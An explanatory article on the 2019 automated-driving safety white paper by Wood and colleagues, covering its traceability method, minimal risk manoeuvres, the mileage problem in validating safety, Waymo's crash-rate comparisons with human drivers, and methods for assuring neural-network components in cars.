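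The names have caused some confusion. The white paper's glossary defines a fail-safe system as one that "still operates in a safe state" after a failure, and a fail-degraded system as one that can still operate safely when degraded. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, a comparison of how engineers define such terms, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found it unclear how the two differ, partly because "system" could mean the whole vehicle or one component. The explanation in the white paper's main text is more useful, since it at least shows which functions need a backup.

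A matrix then links each capability to the principles it serves. Changing modes safely (FD_3) serves eight of the twelve, more than any other capability, which is consistent with the list's emphasis on handovers.

### Elements and architecture

Next, Wood and colleagues assign the capabilities to twenty "elements", which include sensors, maps, planning software, brakes and the power supply. To determine its location (FS_1), for example, the car combines data from its sensors with a detailed map and measurements of its own movement. Localization software then works out where the car is and whether it is still inside its operational design domain. If the software wrongly places the car outside the domain, the system switches itself off in a controlled way, which only inconveniences the passengers. The opposite mistake is dangerous because the car keeps driving in conditions it was not built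 for.

The white paper recommends using at least two of cameras, lidar and radar, and preferably all three, because no single type of sensor is good enough. Cameras are best at identifying objects, but they judge distance poorly and suffer in bad weather. Lidar, which scans with laser light, measures shapes precisely. Radar tracks moving objects well and copes with rain. Two identical cameras would be a poor backup for each other, since low sun could blind both.

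The last step is a "generic architecture", a diagram of how data flows between the elements. Wood and colleagues add monitors for failures and poor performance, and they require the car to keep at least its degraded mode if any one element fails. They then label each element with the capabilities it supports, linking the vehicle's parts to the principles.

### Minimal risk conditions

SAE defines a minimal risk condition as a state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. Most people take this to mean standing still. Wood and colleagues use the term more widely, for any of three conditions:

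- the driver has taken over
- the car is driving with reduced abilities ("limited operation")
- the car has reached a state, such as standstill, in which the system can safely switch off

The first and third are "final", because the automated driving system has no more work to do. Limited operation is temporary. A minimal risk manoeuvre is whatever takes the car from one of these conditions to another, and a car may go through several in a row.

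The wider definition reflects a trade-off between safety and availability. A system that stops at any sign of a problem is of little use to its owner, and stopping on a motorway is dangerous in itself, while a system that never stops is always available but not safe enough. Limited operation is a compromise between these extremes.

### A Highway Pilot loses a sensor at 130 km/h

The white paper's Appendix A applies the method to four imaginary products. One, the Highway Pilot, is a Level 3 system for roads where a barrier or median separates the two directions of traffic. It drives at up to 130 km/h, by day or night, in moderate rain and snow. The driver may look away from the road but must stay fit to take over.

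Suppose slush covers the main front camera while the vehicle is travelling at full speed. The appendix specifies the conditions and manoeuvres for this product but doesn't describe an incident, so the order of the later steps below follows from the paper's general rules.

First, the car has to detect the problem. The camera may have a self-test for blindness, but a sensor cannot always detect its own limits, so Wood and colleagues also recommend comparing sensors. If the radar tracks a lorry ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the software that combines their data can detect that something is wrong. A monitor reports this to the "mode manager", the software that decides how the car should drive (FS_7). Another monitor has already been checking that the degraded mode would work if needed (FD_2).

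The mode manager then chooses a response (FD_4). For reduced sensor performance, the appendix prescribes slowing to 80 km/h while the car stays in its lane and continues to avoid collisions. The car can do this because the Highway Pilot has a second set of sensors and a second copy of most of the elements between them and the brakes, including the planning software and the mode manager.

The lower speed helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 80 km/h the car needs about 38% of the braking distance it needs at 130 km/h, since (80/130)² ≈ 0.38, so it can operate with a much shorter view of the road. If the camera recovers, for instance after a washer cleans it, the car may return to normal operation.

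If the camera stays blind, the car cannot continue limited operation indefinitely, so it prompts the driver to take over. The white paper recommends a prominent signal, such as a sound with a visual warning, and enough time for the driver to understand the traffic situation. Cabin sensors check whether the driver is in the seat with open eyes. The car keeps driving until it detects that the driver has deliberately taken control. This is an improvement on the lane-keeping systems that chime and switch off.

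If nobody responds, the Highway Pilot slows to a stop in its lane. The appendix describes this manoeuvre in two contradictory ways under the same number. In one version, the car keeps its lane and avoids collisions while it stops. In the other, it follows the "last known valid trajectory" to a halt, with a small risk of leaving the lane. Only the first version needs working sensors. Braking from 80 km/h at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes about 5.6 seconds and 62 metres, which is a long way to follow an old trajectory if another car cuts in. Wood and colleagues call the second version "free of unreasonable risk" because the car is very unlikely to leave its lane, but they don't quantify that likelihood.

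### What a complete chain shows

In this example, traceability links every step to an element that carries it out, so a company can make a particular team responsible for the step and an assessor can ask that team for evidence. Missing links are also easy to spot. If no element supported FD_2, the backup would go unchecked. When an engineer edits a line of code, the links show which capabilities need retesting. Mercedes-Benz (2019), Daimler's car brand, emphasized that the links run from the goal of outperforming the average driver down to the safety objectives of individual components.

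This traceability does not prove that automated vehicles are safer than the average driver, although the press release said it "proves" this. Wood and colleagues write that fulfilling the capabilities is "necessary but not sufficient for safe system operation".

The Uber crash in Tempe shows how the two claims differ. Uber's software did predict the paths of the objects it detected, so an engineer could have filled in FS_3 on the chart. But a chart of owners would not have revealed that Uber's requirements left out jaywalkers. The white paper's more detailed advice might have, because it tells designers to expect foreseeable rule-breaking, such as people crossing against a red light. A company's chain will look equally complete whether or not the company follows this advice.

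The same goes for the numbers. The appendix gives 80 km/h as the speed for limited operation without deriving it, so a team can show that its car slows to 80 km/h and still not know whether 60 would have been the right figure. A chain can also be complete and still contain inconsistencies. The white paper's Car Park Pilot has a top speed of 10 km/h in its definition but 60 km/h in the requirements for its steering and brakes. This is probably a copying error, and it is harmless because the product is imaginary.

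A more serious doubt is whether the end of the chain is safe. Wood and colleagues treat a minimal risk condition as a safe state with a tolerable level of risk, but later researchers separate the two. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites Stolte and colleagues for the view that such a condition "may exceed the accepted risk threshold". Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, likewise describe it as merely the least risky state available in the circumstances. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night may be in that state, and its passengers may still be in considerable danger.

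Automated vehicles also need a way to return to normal operation. Wood and colleagues leave out the capabilities for this, on the grounds that they "have no direct safety relevance". That is hard to accept even for the Highway Pilot, which would speed up to 130 km/h with a dirty camera if it wrongly classified the camera as clean. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and found that the right way to leave the resulting condition depends on the reason. A remote operator may have to decide whether a stranded car should stay on the hard shoulder, rejoin the traffic or drive slowly to another spot, possibly with incomplete data and while supervising several other vehicles. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes. Seven years after the white paper, they found that European, German, Swiss and US rules still lacked detailed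 specifications for leaving a minimal risk condition.

Better requirements would solve only some of these problems. Wood and colleagues accept that designers cannot foresee every combination of sun angle, pedestrians' clothing and objects blocking the view. They rely on testing for dangers that nobody has thought to write down.

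## How the white paper proposed to show that a vehicle is safer than the average driver

The tests have to show that a car meets the white paper's goal, a positive risk balance compared with the average human driver. But serious crashes are so rare that a company can't drive a test fleet far enough to measure how often they happen before it puts the cars on sale.

### Safer on balance

The goal came from a commission on the ethics of automated driving, which Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. Under the second of the twenty rules in the commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving,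 "in other words a positive balance of risks". The third rule allows for some unavoidable accidents if the balance is positive, and makes public authorities responsible for licensing and monitoring the cars.

Wood and colleagues adopted the goal but gave the company a larger role. Their glossary defines an acceptable risk as one that the developing company argues is acceptable and that also meets legal and social criteria. They compare the car with human drivers in the same operational design domain, so their Highway Pilot is compared with people driving on motorways, not on country lanes. The comparison includes the moments just before and after a handover.

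They also make an allowance. A "slightly negative safety balance" in rare, improbable scenarios may be acceptable if the total across all situations is still positive. Suppose a car has half the human risk per kilometre on 99% of its distance and five times the human risk on the other 1%. Its overall risk is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.545

of the human level. Five times is hardly "slightly", but the sum shows how forgiving an average can be. The car could be 50 times as dangerous as a person on that 1% and still roughly break even.

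This calculation assumes that human drivers face the same risk on every kilometre. If the 1% is thick fog, in which people crash ten times as often, the car's overall risk rises to 0.91 of the human level, and most of the benefit disappears. A company therefore has to know how common the bad situations are and how well people drive in them. Wood and colleagues set no limit on how much worse the car may be in those situations, or on who may bear the extra risk.

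The white paper also does not say how much safer than a human the car should be overall. Michael O'Brien of the mapping company HERE, who co-wrote it, said in HERE's *How the automotive industry is putting safety first for automated driving* that automated vehicles should be "at least twice as safe" as cars driven by humans. The car in the first example would just miss that target.

### How far a test fleet would have to drive

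Human drivers crash less often than discussions of human error usually suggest. Wood and colleagues cite German statistics showing an average of 300,000 km between crashes of any severity, compared with about 700,000 km of driving in a lifetime. They give the distance between fatal crashes as 228 million km in the United States and 661 million km on the German Autobahn.

Suppose a test fleet drives *n* kilometres without a crash. If its true crash rate is *r* per kilometre and crashes happen independently, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the company needs a distance so long that a fleet with rate *r* would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a crash. For any confidence level *C*, that distance is

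*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*.

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the fleet has to drive three times the average distance that human drivers travel between crashes, without crashing.

| Human benchmark | Distance between crashes | Crash-free distance needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash | 300,000 km | 0.9 million km |
| Fatal crash, United States | 228 million km | 683 million km |
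| Fatal crash, Autobahn | 661 million km | 1.98 billion km |

A hundred cars driving at 130 km/h day and night would need 17 years to cover the Autobahn distance. The test takes longer when the human drivers are safer.

Two researchers at the policy institute RAND had already made this argument. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used an almost identical formula and a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They arrived at 275 million miles without a death. (Their rate means one death per 148 million km, a much shorter distance than the white paper's 228 million km between fatal crashes. The two figures would agree only if the average fatal crash killed about 1.5 people, which is implausible, so the white paper probably flatters American drivers.)

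A clean record of that length only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that this rate is 20% lower than the human rate. For the second calculation, they required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph.

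| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than people, with no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

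Larger improvements are easier to detect. A car that met O'Brien's target and halved the death rate would need to drive between one and two billion miles to show it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever else they tried.

They thought even these distances were optimistic, because the human death rate used as the benchmark changes over time. American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports no improvement since 2014, with the rate between 1.1 and 1.4.

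Wood and colleagues quote Kalra and Paddock, accept their point, and suggest "several million kilometers" of real driving for the Highway Pilot. That is enough to learn something about minor crashes. But five million kilometres is only 0.25% of the Autobahn distance in the first table, so the rest of the case has to come from other kinds of evidence.

### Scenarios instead of kilometres

Most kilometres on a motorway tell an engineer very little, because nothing happens. Wood and colleagues therefore propose to sort the situations a car may meet into "equivalence classes" and to run a fairly small number of tests in each class. They describe a situation in six layers, following the German research project PEGASUS:

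1. the layout and surface of the road
2. signs, barriers and markings
3. temporary changes, such as roadworks
4. other road users and what they are doing
5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as the map

Engineers then describe each scenario in increasing detail. A functional scenario might be a car cutting in ahead on a wet road. The logical version gives ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete version fixes every value so a team can run it as a test.

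Classes of scenarios are necessary because the number of concrete scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and a simulator that ran one per second would need more than 300 years to finish.

The method assumes that a car that passes a few tests in a class would pass the others. This is reasonable for brakes, whose performance changes smoothly with speed and grip. It is much less certain for a camera system, which may recognize a pedestrian in a light coat but miss the same person in a dark one. The method also assumes that engineers have thought of all the classes that matter. At Uber, engineers who had left jaywalkers out of the requirements could easily have left them out of the test classes. Wood and colleagues use open-road driving partly to check this assumption, since it may reveal a situation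 that fits none of the classes.

### Simulation and staged tests

Simulation lets a team run scenarios that would be too dangerous or too slow to stage on a road. The team can test the software alone, test it on the car's real computer, or put a person in a driving simulator. It can also replay recorded sensor data through a new version of the software.

Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how closely the models match reality. A team can't produce heavy fog on a test track, for example, and they write that simulating it with imperfect sensor models has "limited meaning". They suggest checking each simulation against a more realistic one, and the most realistic against actual driving. Nobody can check every unusual case this way, so they propose checking a selection and testing the models of individual parts separately.

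To turn simulated results into a crash rate, a team also needs to know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by simulating continuous traffic rather than a fixed list of scenarios. Its developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. They estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. It also leaves out perception errors, because the simulator gave the software the exact position of every object.

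In a Level 3 car, the driver who has to take over is another source of uncertainty. Wood and colleagues want companies to test this in stages. A company would find the worst situations in simulation and try them on people in a driving simulator, then move to a test track, first with a safety driver, then with expert drivers and finally with trained customers. It would repeat the track stages on open roads before reducing the training and expanding to the full operational design domain. This assumes that people in a study behave like owners who have used the system for months, but Wood and colleagues warn that long use may reduce a driver's awareness.

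Safety drivers also make road tests harder to interpret. They take over to prevent crashes, so someone has to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed without them.

### Signs that come before crashes

Some kinds of bad driving are much more common than crashes, so a company can measure them over a shorter distance. Wood and colleagues take this idea from another RAND study, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes "lagging" measures, such as crashes, injuries and deaths, from "leading" measures, which should predict them. The study discusses three leading measures: traffic violations, times a person has to take over from the system, and "roadmanship", a combined measure of how well the car drives among others.

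Running a red light at an empty junction hurts nobody, but a car that does it often will eventually do it when someone is crossing. A company can count such violations within weeks and compare how often its cars and human drivers commit them.

This works only if the measure predicts harm for machines as well as for people. A person who speeds may also take other risks, but a computer may obey every speed limit and still fail to detect a cyclist. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also require that companies be unable to manipulate a measure, but the number of takeovers seems easy to manipulate. A company can lower it by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, and a safety driver who is watching television will rarely do so. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, whose test car later killed the woman in Tempe, asked RAND for the framework in the summer of 2017.

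### Testing the parts, then watching the road

A company can also test the car's elements separately. It might compare the localization system with a reference instrument about ten times as accurate, or feed the planning software an invented list of objects and check that it finds a path between them. Separate tests cut down the number of combinations, but they assume that faults don't arise from the way the parts work together. (Components that use machine learning resist further division, so a team has to test each of those as a whole.)

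Wood and colleagues ask for evidence that redundant parts are independent, because a shared cause of failure can make a backup much less effective. If two sensors each miss an object once in 10,000 times and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million times. But if 1% of those misses have a shared cause that blinds both sensors, such as slush across the front of the car, both will miss it about once in a million times, or a hundred times as often. Tests of each sensor alone would not reveal this.

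The last source of evidence is monitoring the fleet after release. Monitoring covers more kilometres than any test programme can and finds scenarios that nobody had considered. It depends on the company noticing dangerous events and on the car already being reasonably safe at release. Some of the evidence that the car is safer than the average driver therefore comes only after the public is sharing the road with it. The Ethics Commission allowed for this by asking for a forecast, namely that automated driving "promises" to reduce harm.

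Wood and colleagues don't explain how to combine all this into one estimate of risk. They write that they have only "roughly" outlined the methods, and they leave confidence levels to a later version. A company that followed the white paper would have many good reasons to believe its car was safer than a human driver, but it would not have an overall risk estimate to prove it.

### Why a software update weakens the evidence

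The mileage formula applies to a fleet whose crash rate stays the same. A software update may raise or lower that rate, and the company can't tell which from the kilometres driven before the update. If a fleet has driven 600 million km without a fatal crash and then receives new planning software, the record is, strictly, evidence only about the vehicles with the old software.

Starting again from zero after every update would make validation impossible, so Wood and colleagues suggest ways to keep some of the old evidence. They advise companies to change the design as little as possible once validation has begun. After a change, engineers use the traceability links to choose which tests to repeat. They can also run the new software in the car without giving it control, and compare its decisions with those of the old version. This last method can't show how traffic would have reacted to the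 new software's decisions.

All of this assumes that engineers can tell which parts of the car a change affects. That assumption is more likely to hold for a change such as a new brake supplier than for a change to software in which many functions share the same data. Expanding the operational design domain has much the same effect as an update, because evidence from dry Phoenix is little help in judging how safely the car drives in snow.

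### What Waymo's cars have shown since

The best evidence on whether an automated car can be safer than human drivers now comes from Waymo, which did not sign the white paper. Its Level 4 robotaxis, which have no one at the wheel, had driven 271 million miles by the company's September 2026 release, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

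Waymo's researchers have published comparisons with human drivers as the company's vehicles have driven more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two, both by Kusano and colleagues. The later one, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and splits crashes into eleven groups. The biggest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries were also significantly less frequent.

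Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles in four cities. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. The gap in claims hardly narrowed, so Waymo's advantage does not simply come from comparing new robotaxis with old cars.

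In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, published an independent comparison of Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its main figures. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) is the source for Waymo's own claim in September.

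| Study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars | 86% fewer property-damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
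| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 4.06 crashes per million miles | 68% fewer crashes (1.28 per million miles) |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271 million | Waymo's estimate for human drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The IIHS rate implies about 64 Waymo crashes. If the human rate is exact, the usual 95% range for a count of 64 gives a reduction of about 60% to 76%. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes, and if that is an 82% reduction, its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The same calculation then gives a narrower range of roughly 79% to 84%.

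The human benchmark is now a bigger source of doubt than the number of miles. Waymo's figures imply that people would have had 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's national figure was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, only slightly worse than Waymo's rate of about 0.68. The national figure is the wrong comparison, because it includes motorways and rural roads and counts injured people rather than the vehicles involved. But someone has to choose the right benchmark, and Waymo chose the one used in its September release.

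Unreported crashes complicate the choice. Robotaxi operators have to report crashes to the federal regulator, while many human drivers never call the police. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated total of 382, so including unreported crashes about doubles the human rate. A robotaxi fleet with 190 crashes per 100 million miles could therefore look no better than human drivers if only their reported crashes are counted, but about 50% better if the estimated total is used. Adjusting for unreported crashes is fair, but it makes the result depend heavily on an estimate. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects more generally that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

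*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the total. The results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues, which is useful support from a different method. But the comparison can't establish that Waymo is safer overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

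The average also hides large differences between cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the IIHS found crash rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception to Waymo's lower crash rate. A company's overall advantage could shrink as it expands into cities where driving is harder, even if its software keeps improving.

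Outsiders have trouble investigating such differences. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of automated-driving companies, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The companies share little beyond what the law requires. Public crash records often omit the exact time, the car's speed and its path, so researchers can count crashes but often can't work out why they happened.

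The software has changed over those 271 million miles too, so the record covers a series of versions. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, which means about 100 million date from 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was about 80% at 7.1 million miles and still is, which is reassuring but does not guarantee anything about the next version.

Even with these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. It comes from crash reports and insurance claims, and an independent body has also found a large reduction. It does not validate the white paper's method, because Waymo's cars drove most of the miles studied while carrying paying passengers, whereas Wood and colleagues wanted to build most of the case before release. It is also weak evidence about a Level 3 car whose owner has to take over on the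 motorway.

### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Driving 271 million miles would not show with confidence that a vehicle is safer than the average driver, because the number of deaths expected over that distance is small and depends heavily on chance. At the recent American rates of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused three or four.

By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, Waymo would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and it has almost reached that distance. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, the minimum drops to 224 million miles, which Waymo has passed. But both figures assume no deaths at all, and a fair count has to include deaths in crashes that somebody else caused, because the human rate includes them. With one death, the minimum at the 2022 rate rises to 354 million miles,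 and with two it rises to 470 million.

The national death rate may also be the wrong comparison for cars that mostly drive in cities, where speeds are lower but there are more pedestrians. Serious crashes happen often enough to be a better guide than deaths for now. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's figure. That figure makes a lower death rate likely, but deaths in very high-speed crashes may follow a different pattern from serious injuries in cities.

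## Neural networks as car components, 2019 to 2026

Crash counts describe a whole vehicle. To judge a car before it has a crash record, an assessor has to examine its software. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming with handwritten rules. Wood and colleagues conceded in 2019 that existing standards did not solve the problem of assuring that artificial intelligence is safe. Radlak and colleagues noted that the general standard behind ISO 26262 recommended against using AI algorithms.

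The basic idea of the white paper's own proposal, in Appendix B, is to treat a neural network as one more car component, with a specification, tests and a file of evidence. A disclaimer at the top of the appendix describes it as potential solutions and guidance rather than a complete method.

### Detecting a pedestrian, in four stages

The appendix's example is a network that detects objects in three dimensions. The network takes in camera images, lidar measurements or both. For each object it finds, it outputs a box with a position and a size, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Other software predicts where a pedestrian will go and plans a path around her.

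Engineers can completely specify how a brake should work before building it, but they can't write a complete definition of what counts as a pedestrian. Radlak and colleagues cite earlier research which found that rules can only partly define such a category and that examples have to supply the rest. The dataset therefore becomes part of the specification, and much of the appendix is about data.

In the first stage, "define", the team decides which types of object the network must detect, how often it must detect them, and whether to include objects on the hard shoulder as well as those in the lane. It then chooses a measure for each safety requirement, such as the detection rate, the delay before an answer, robustness to small disturbances in the input, or performance on new data from the same operational design domain. The list also includes "understandability", although the appendix gives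 no unit for it.

In the second stage, "specify", the team designs the network and prepares separate datasets for training it, checking its progress during training, and testing it afterwards. The data should include hard cases, such as pedestrians at night, as well as scenes with nothing to detect, which teach the network not to raise false alarms. People label the data by drawing boxes around objects by hand or by correcting boxes that another network has drawn. The labels must be consistent, so someone has to decide whether a person on a Segway is a "person" or a "cyclist". Networks do poorly with classes that are hard to separate, such as children and adults, but a class as broad as "dynamic object" gives the planning software too little information to react safely.

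Wood and colleagues recommend a uniformly distributed dataset, in which rare conditions appear about as often as common ones. This helps a network learn the rare conditions, but it makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and 10% of the pedestrians on the road are out at night. It would miss 0.29% of pedestrians on the road, but 1.05% on a test set split evenly between day and night. To state a failure rate for real traffic, a team has to correct for this difference or test on data with the same proportions as real traffic.

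In the third stage, "develop and evaluate", the team trains the network by reducing its "loss", a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. An ordinary loss function may give a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement the same weight as one directly ahead, so the appendix suggests adding terms for safety requirements. When the network fails on some kind of scene, the team adds more examples of that kind and retrains it. The team then compresses the network to fit the car's computer, for instance by deleting less important parameters. Compression can make a network less robust, so the team has to repeat its measurements.

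In the last stage, "deploy and monitor", the team checks whether data from the road still resemble the training data. If electric scooters appear in a city and the training data include none, the team may have to collect pictures of them and retrain the network, or restrict where the cars drive.

| Stage | What the team produces |
| --- | --- |
| Define | Dataset and labelling specifications, requirements for the network, list of performance measures |
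| Specify | Labelled datasets, reports on label quality and data coverage, network design |
| Develop and evaluate | Record of training settings and the data used at each step, test reports, record of compression |
| Deploy and monitor | Reports on performance, rare cases and shifts in the data |

### Four weaknesses and the guards against them

Wood and colleagues list four reasons why a network still needs watching after it has passed its tests.

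- It cannot detect "unknown unknowns". A network trained on cars, bicycles and pedestrians will give some answer when it meets a horse, but it has no class for one.
- It tends to be overconfident, even in unclear situations.
- It may rely on features that mean nothing to a person. A network might learn to recognize cyclists partly by the painted lane beneath them, for example.
- Its performance can change when its input differs even slightly from the training data, which is the distributional shift that worried AI researchers.

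The overconfidence comes from the labels. A person who labels a blurred figure at dusk writes "pedestrian" without recording any doubt. A common loss function is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, while 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. If all the similar images in the training set have the same label, the network's loss is lower when it gives that label a probability near 1 for every one of them.

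One safeguard is to estimate the uncertainty in the network's output separately. Some of it comes from the scene, as when fog hides half a figure, and the driving software can respond by slowing down. The rest comes from gaps in the network's training, which more data could fill. In a method called Monte Carlo dropout, engineers run the same image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the boxes it draws around objects differ a lot from run to run, the uncertainty is high.

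Another safeguard is the "observer", a program that runs beside the network and checks for signs of error. It might check whether a detected car has suddenly shrunk to the size of a bicycle, whether the input resembles the training data, or which parts of the image influenced the output. An observer is much less useful when the network fails to draw a box around an object, because there is no size or movement to check.

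Engineers can also combine the outputs of several networks. This helps if the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same data may well miss the same pedestrian.

The most influential of these ideas is the "doer/checker" design, which the appendix takes from a 2018 paper by Koopman and Wagner. The doer is a complex program, such as a neural network that plans the car's path. The checker is a simpler program that encodes the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and takes over when the doer crosses it. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If the doer's plan has the car still travelling at 50 km/h when it is 10 metres from a stationary lorry, the checker can reject the plan without analysing how the doer produced it.

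This lets engineers concentrate their strictest methods on a small piece of software. But if the checker relies on the same faulty list of objects as the doer, it will approve a path straight into the lorry. Engineers also have to set the boundary precisely, since a checker that is too strict will brake constantly and one that is too lenient will intervene too late.

### From a question about AI to a file of documents

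An assessor who follows the appendix can ask whether the dataset specification covers pedestrians at night, whether the test data were separate from the training data, and whether the detection rate meets its target. A team can answer each question with a document or a measurement, and the assessor doesn't have to decide whether a neural network is safe in general.

However, Radlak and colleagues point out that the appendix neither defines precisely which documents the file should contain nor connects them to those that ISO 26262 requires. They also mention a study that identified 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision, so a thorough specification might be very long.

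Choosing targets that make the vehicle safe is harder. A detector might miss pedestrians in one video frame in 1,000. If the misses are scattered, it detects each pedestrian again a fraction of a second later, and the car drives normally. But a detector with the same average could instead miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame. Engineers need to know how errors cluster and how the rest of the car responds to them. The appendix has no method for deriving an acceptable error rate from an acceptable crash rate.

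### The case for and against separate modules

Wood and colleagues limit the appendix to supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. They also exclude end-to-end networks, which convert raw sensor data directly into control commands. This exclusion is understandable, because such networks don't output boxes around detected objects, so an assessor has no detection rate to check.

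But the boxes also discard information. A box labelled "pedestrian" does not record whether she is looking at her phone or at the approaching car, and the planning software can't recover that detail. Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. If *X* is the sensor data, *Z* is the list of boxes that software computes from *X*, and *A* is the right action, then

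*I*(*Z*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *A*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The boxes can never contain more information about the right action than the sensor data do, and they usually contain less. Engineers could add a field for where a pedestrian is looking, then one for a raised hand, and then one for a ball rolling out between parked cars, but the list has no obvious end.

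Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported a post in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, argued for end-to-end systems. He called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" and thinks human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code. End-to-end training can also correct every part of the system at once. If the car brakes too late, training can change how the network perceives the road as well as how it plans. When modules are trained separately, the detector may keep improving in ways that don't affect the driving.

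Engineers can find mistakes more easily in modules than in an end-to-end network. They can test a detector against labelled boxes without driving the car. After a crash, they can find out whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her but planned badly. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that an end-to-end network will use the extra information well. The network might learn an accidental pattern from it, and discarding irrelevant detail is one way to prevent that.

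### What Tesla, Wayve, Waymo and Nvidia do

Tesla uses a single network for the whole task, with cameras but no radar, lidar or high-definition maps. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on a talk that Elluswamy gave in October 2025, the input comes to about two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, including 30 seconds of video from seven cameras. The network has to turn these into two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. The problem of meaningless features, raised in the white paper, becomes more serious with so many inputs, and Elluswamy stressed in his slides the need to learn the correct causal connection. He also listed interpretability, safety guarantees and evaluation as main challenges.

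Tesla no longer relies on a human supervisor in every car. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that the company's robotaxis in Austin were operating without a safety driver, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Tesla has said less in public than Waymo or Nvidia about independent checks on the network's output.

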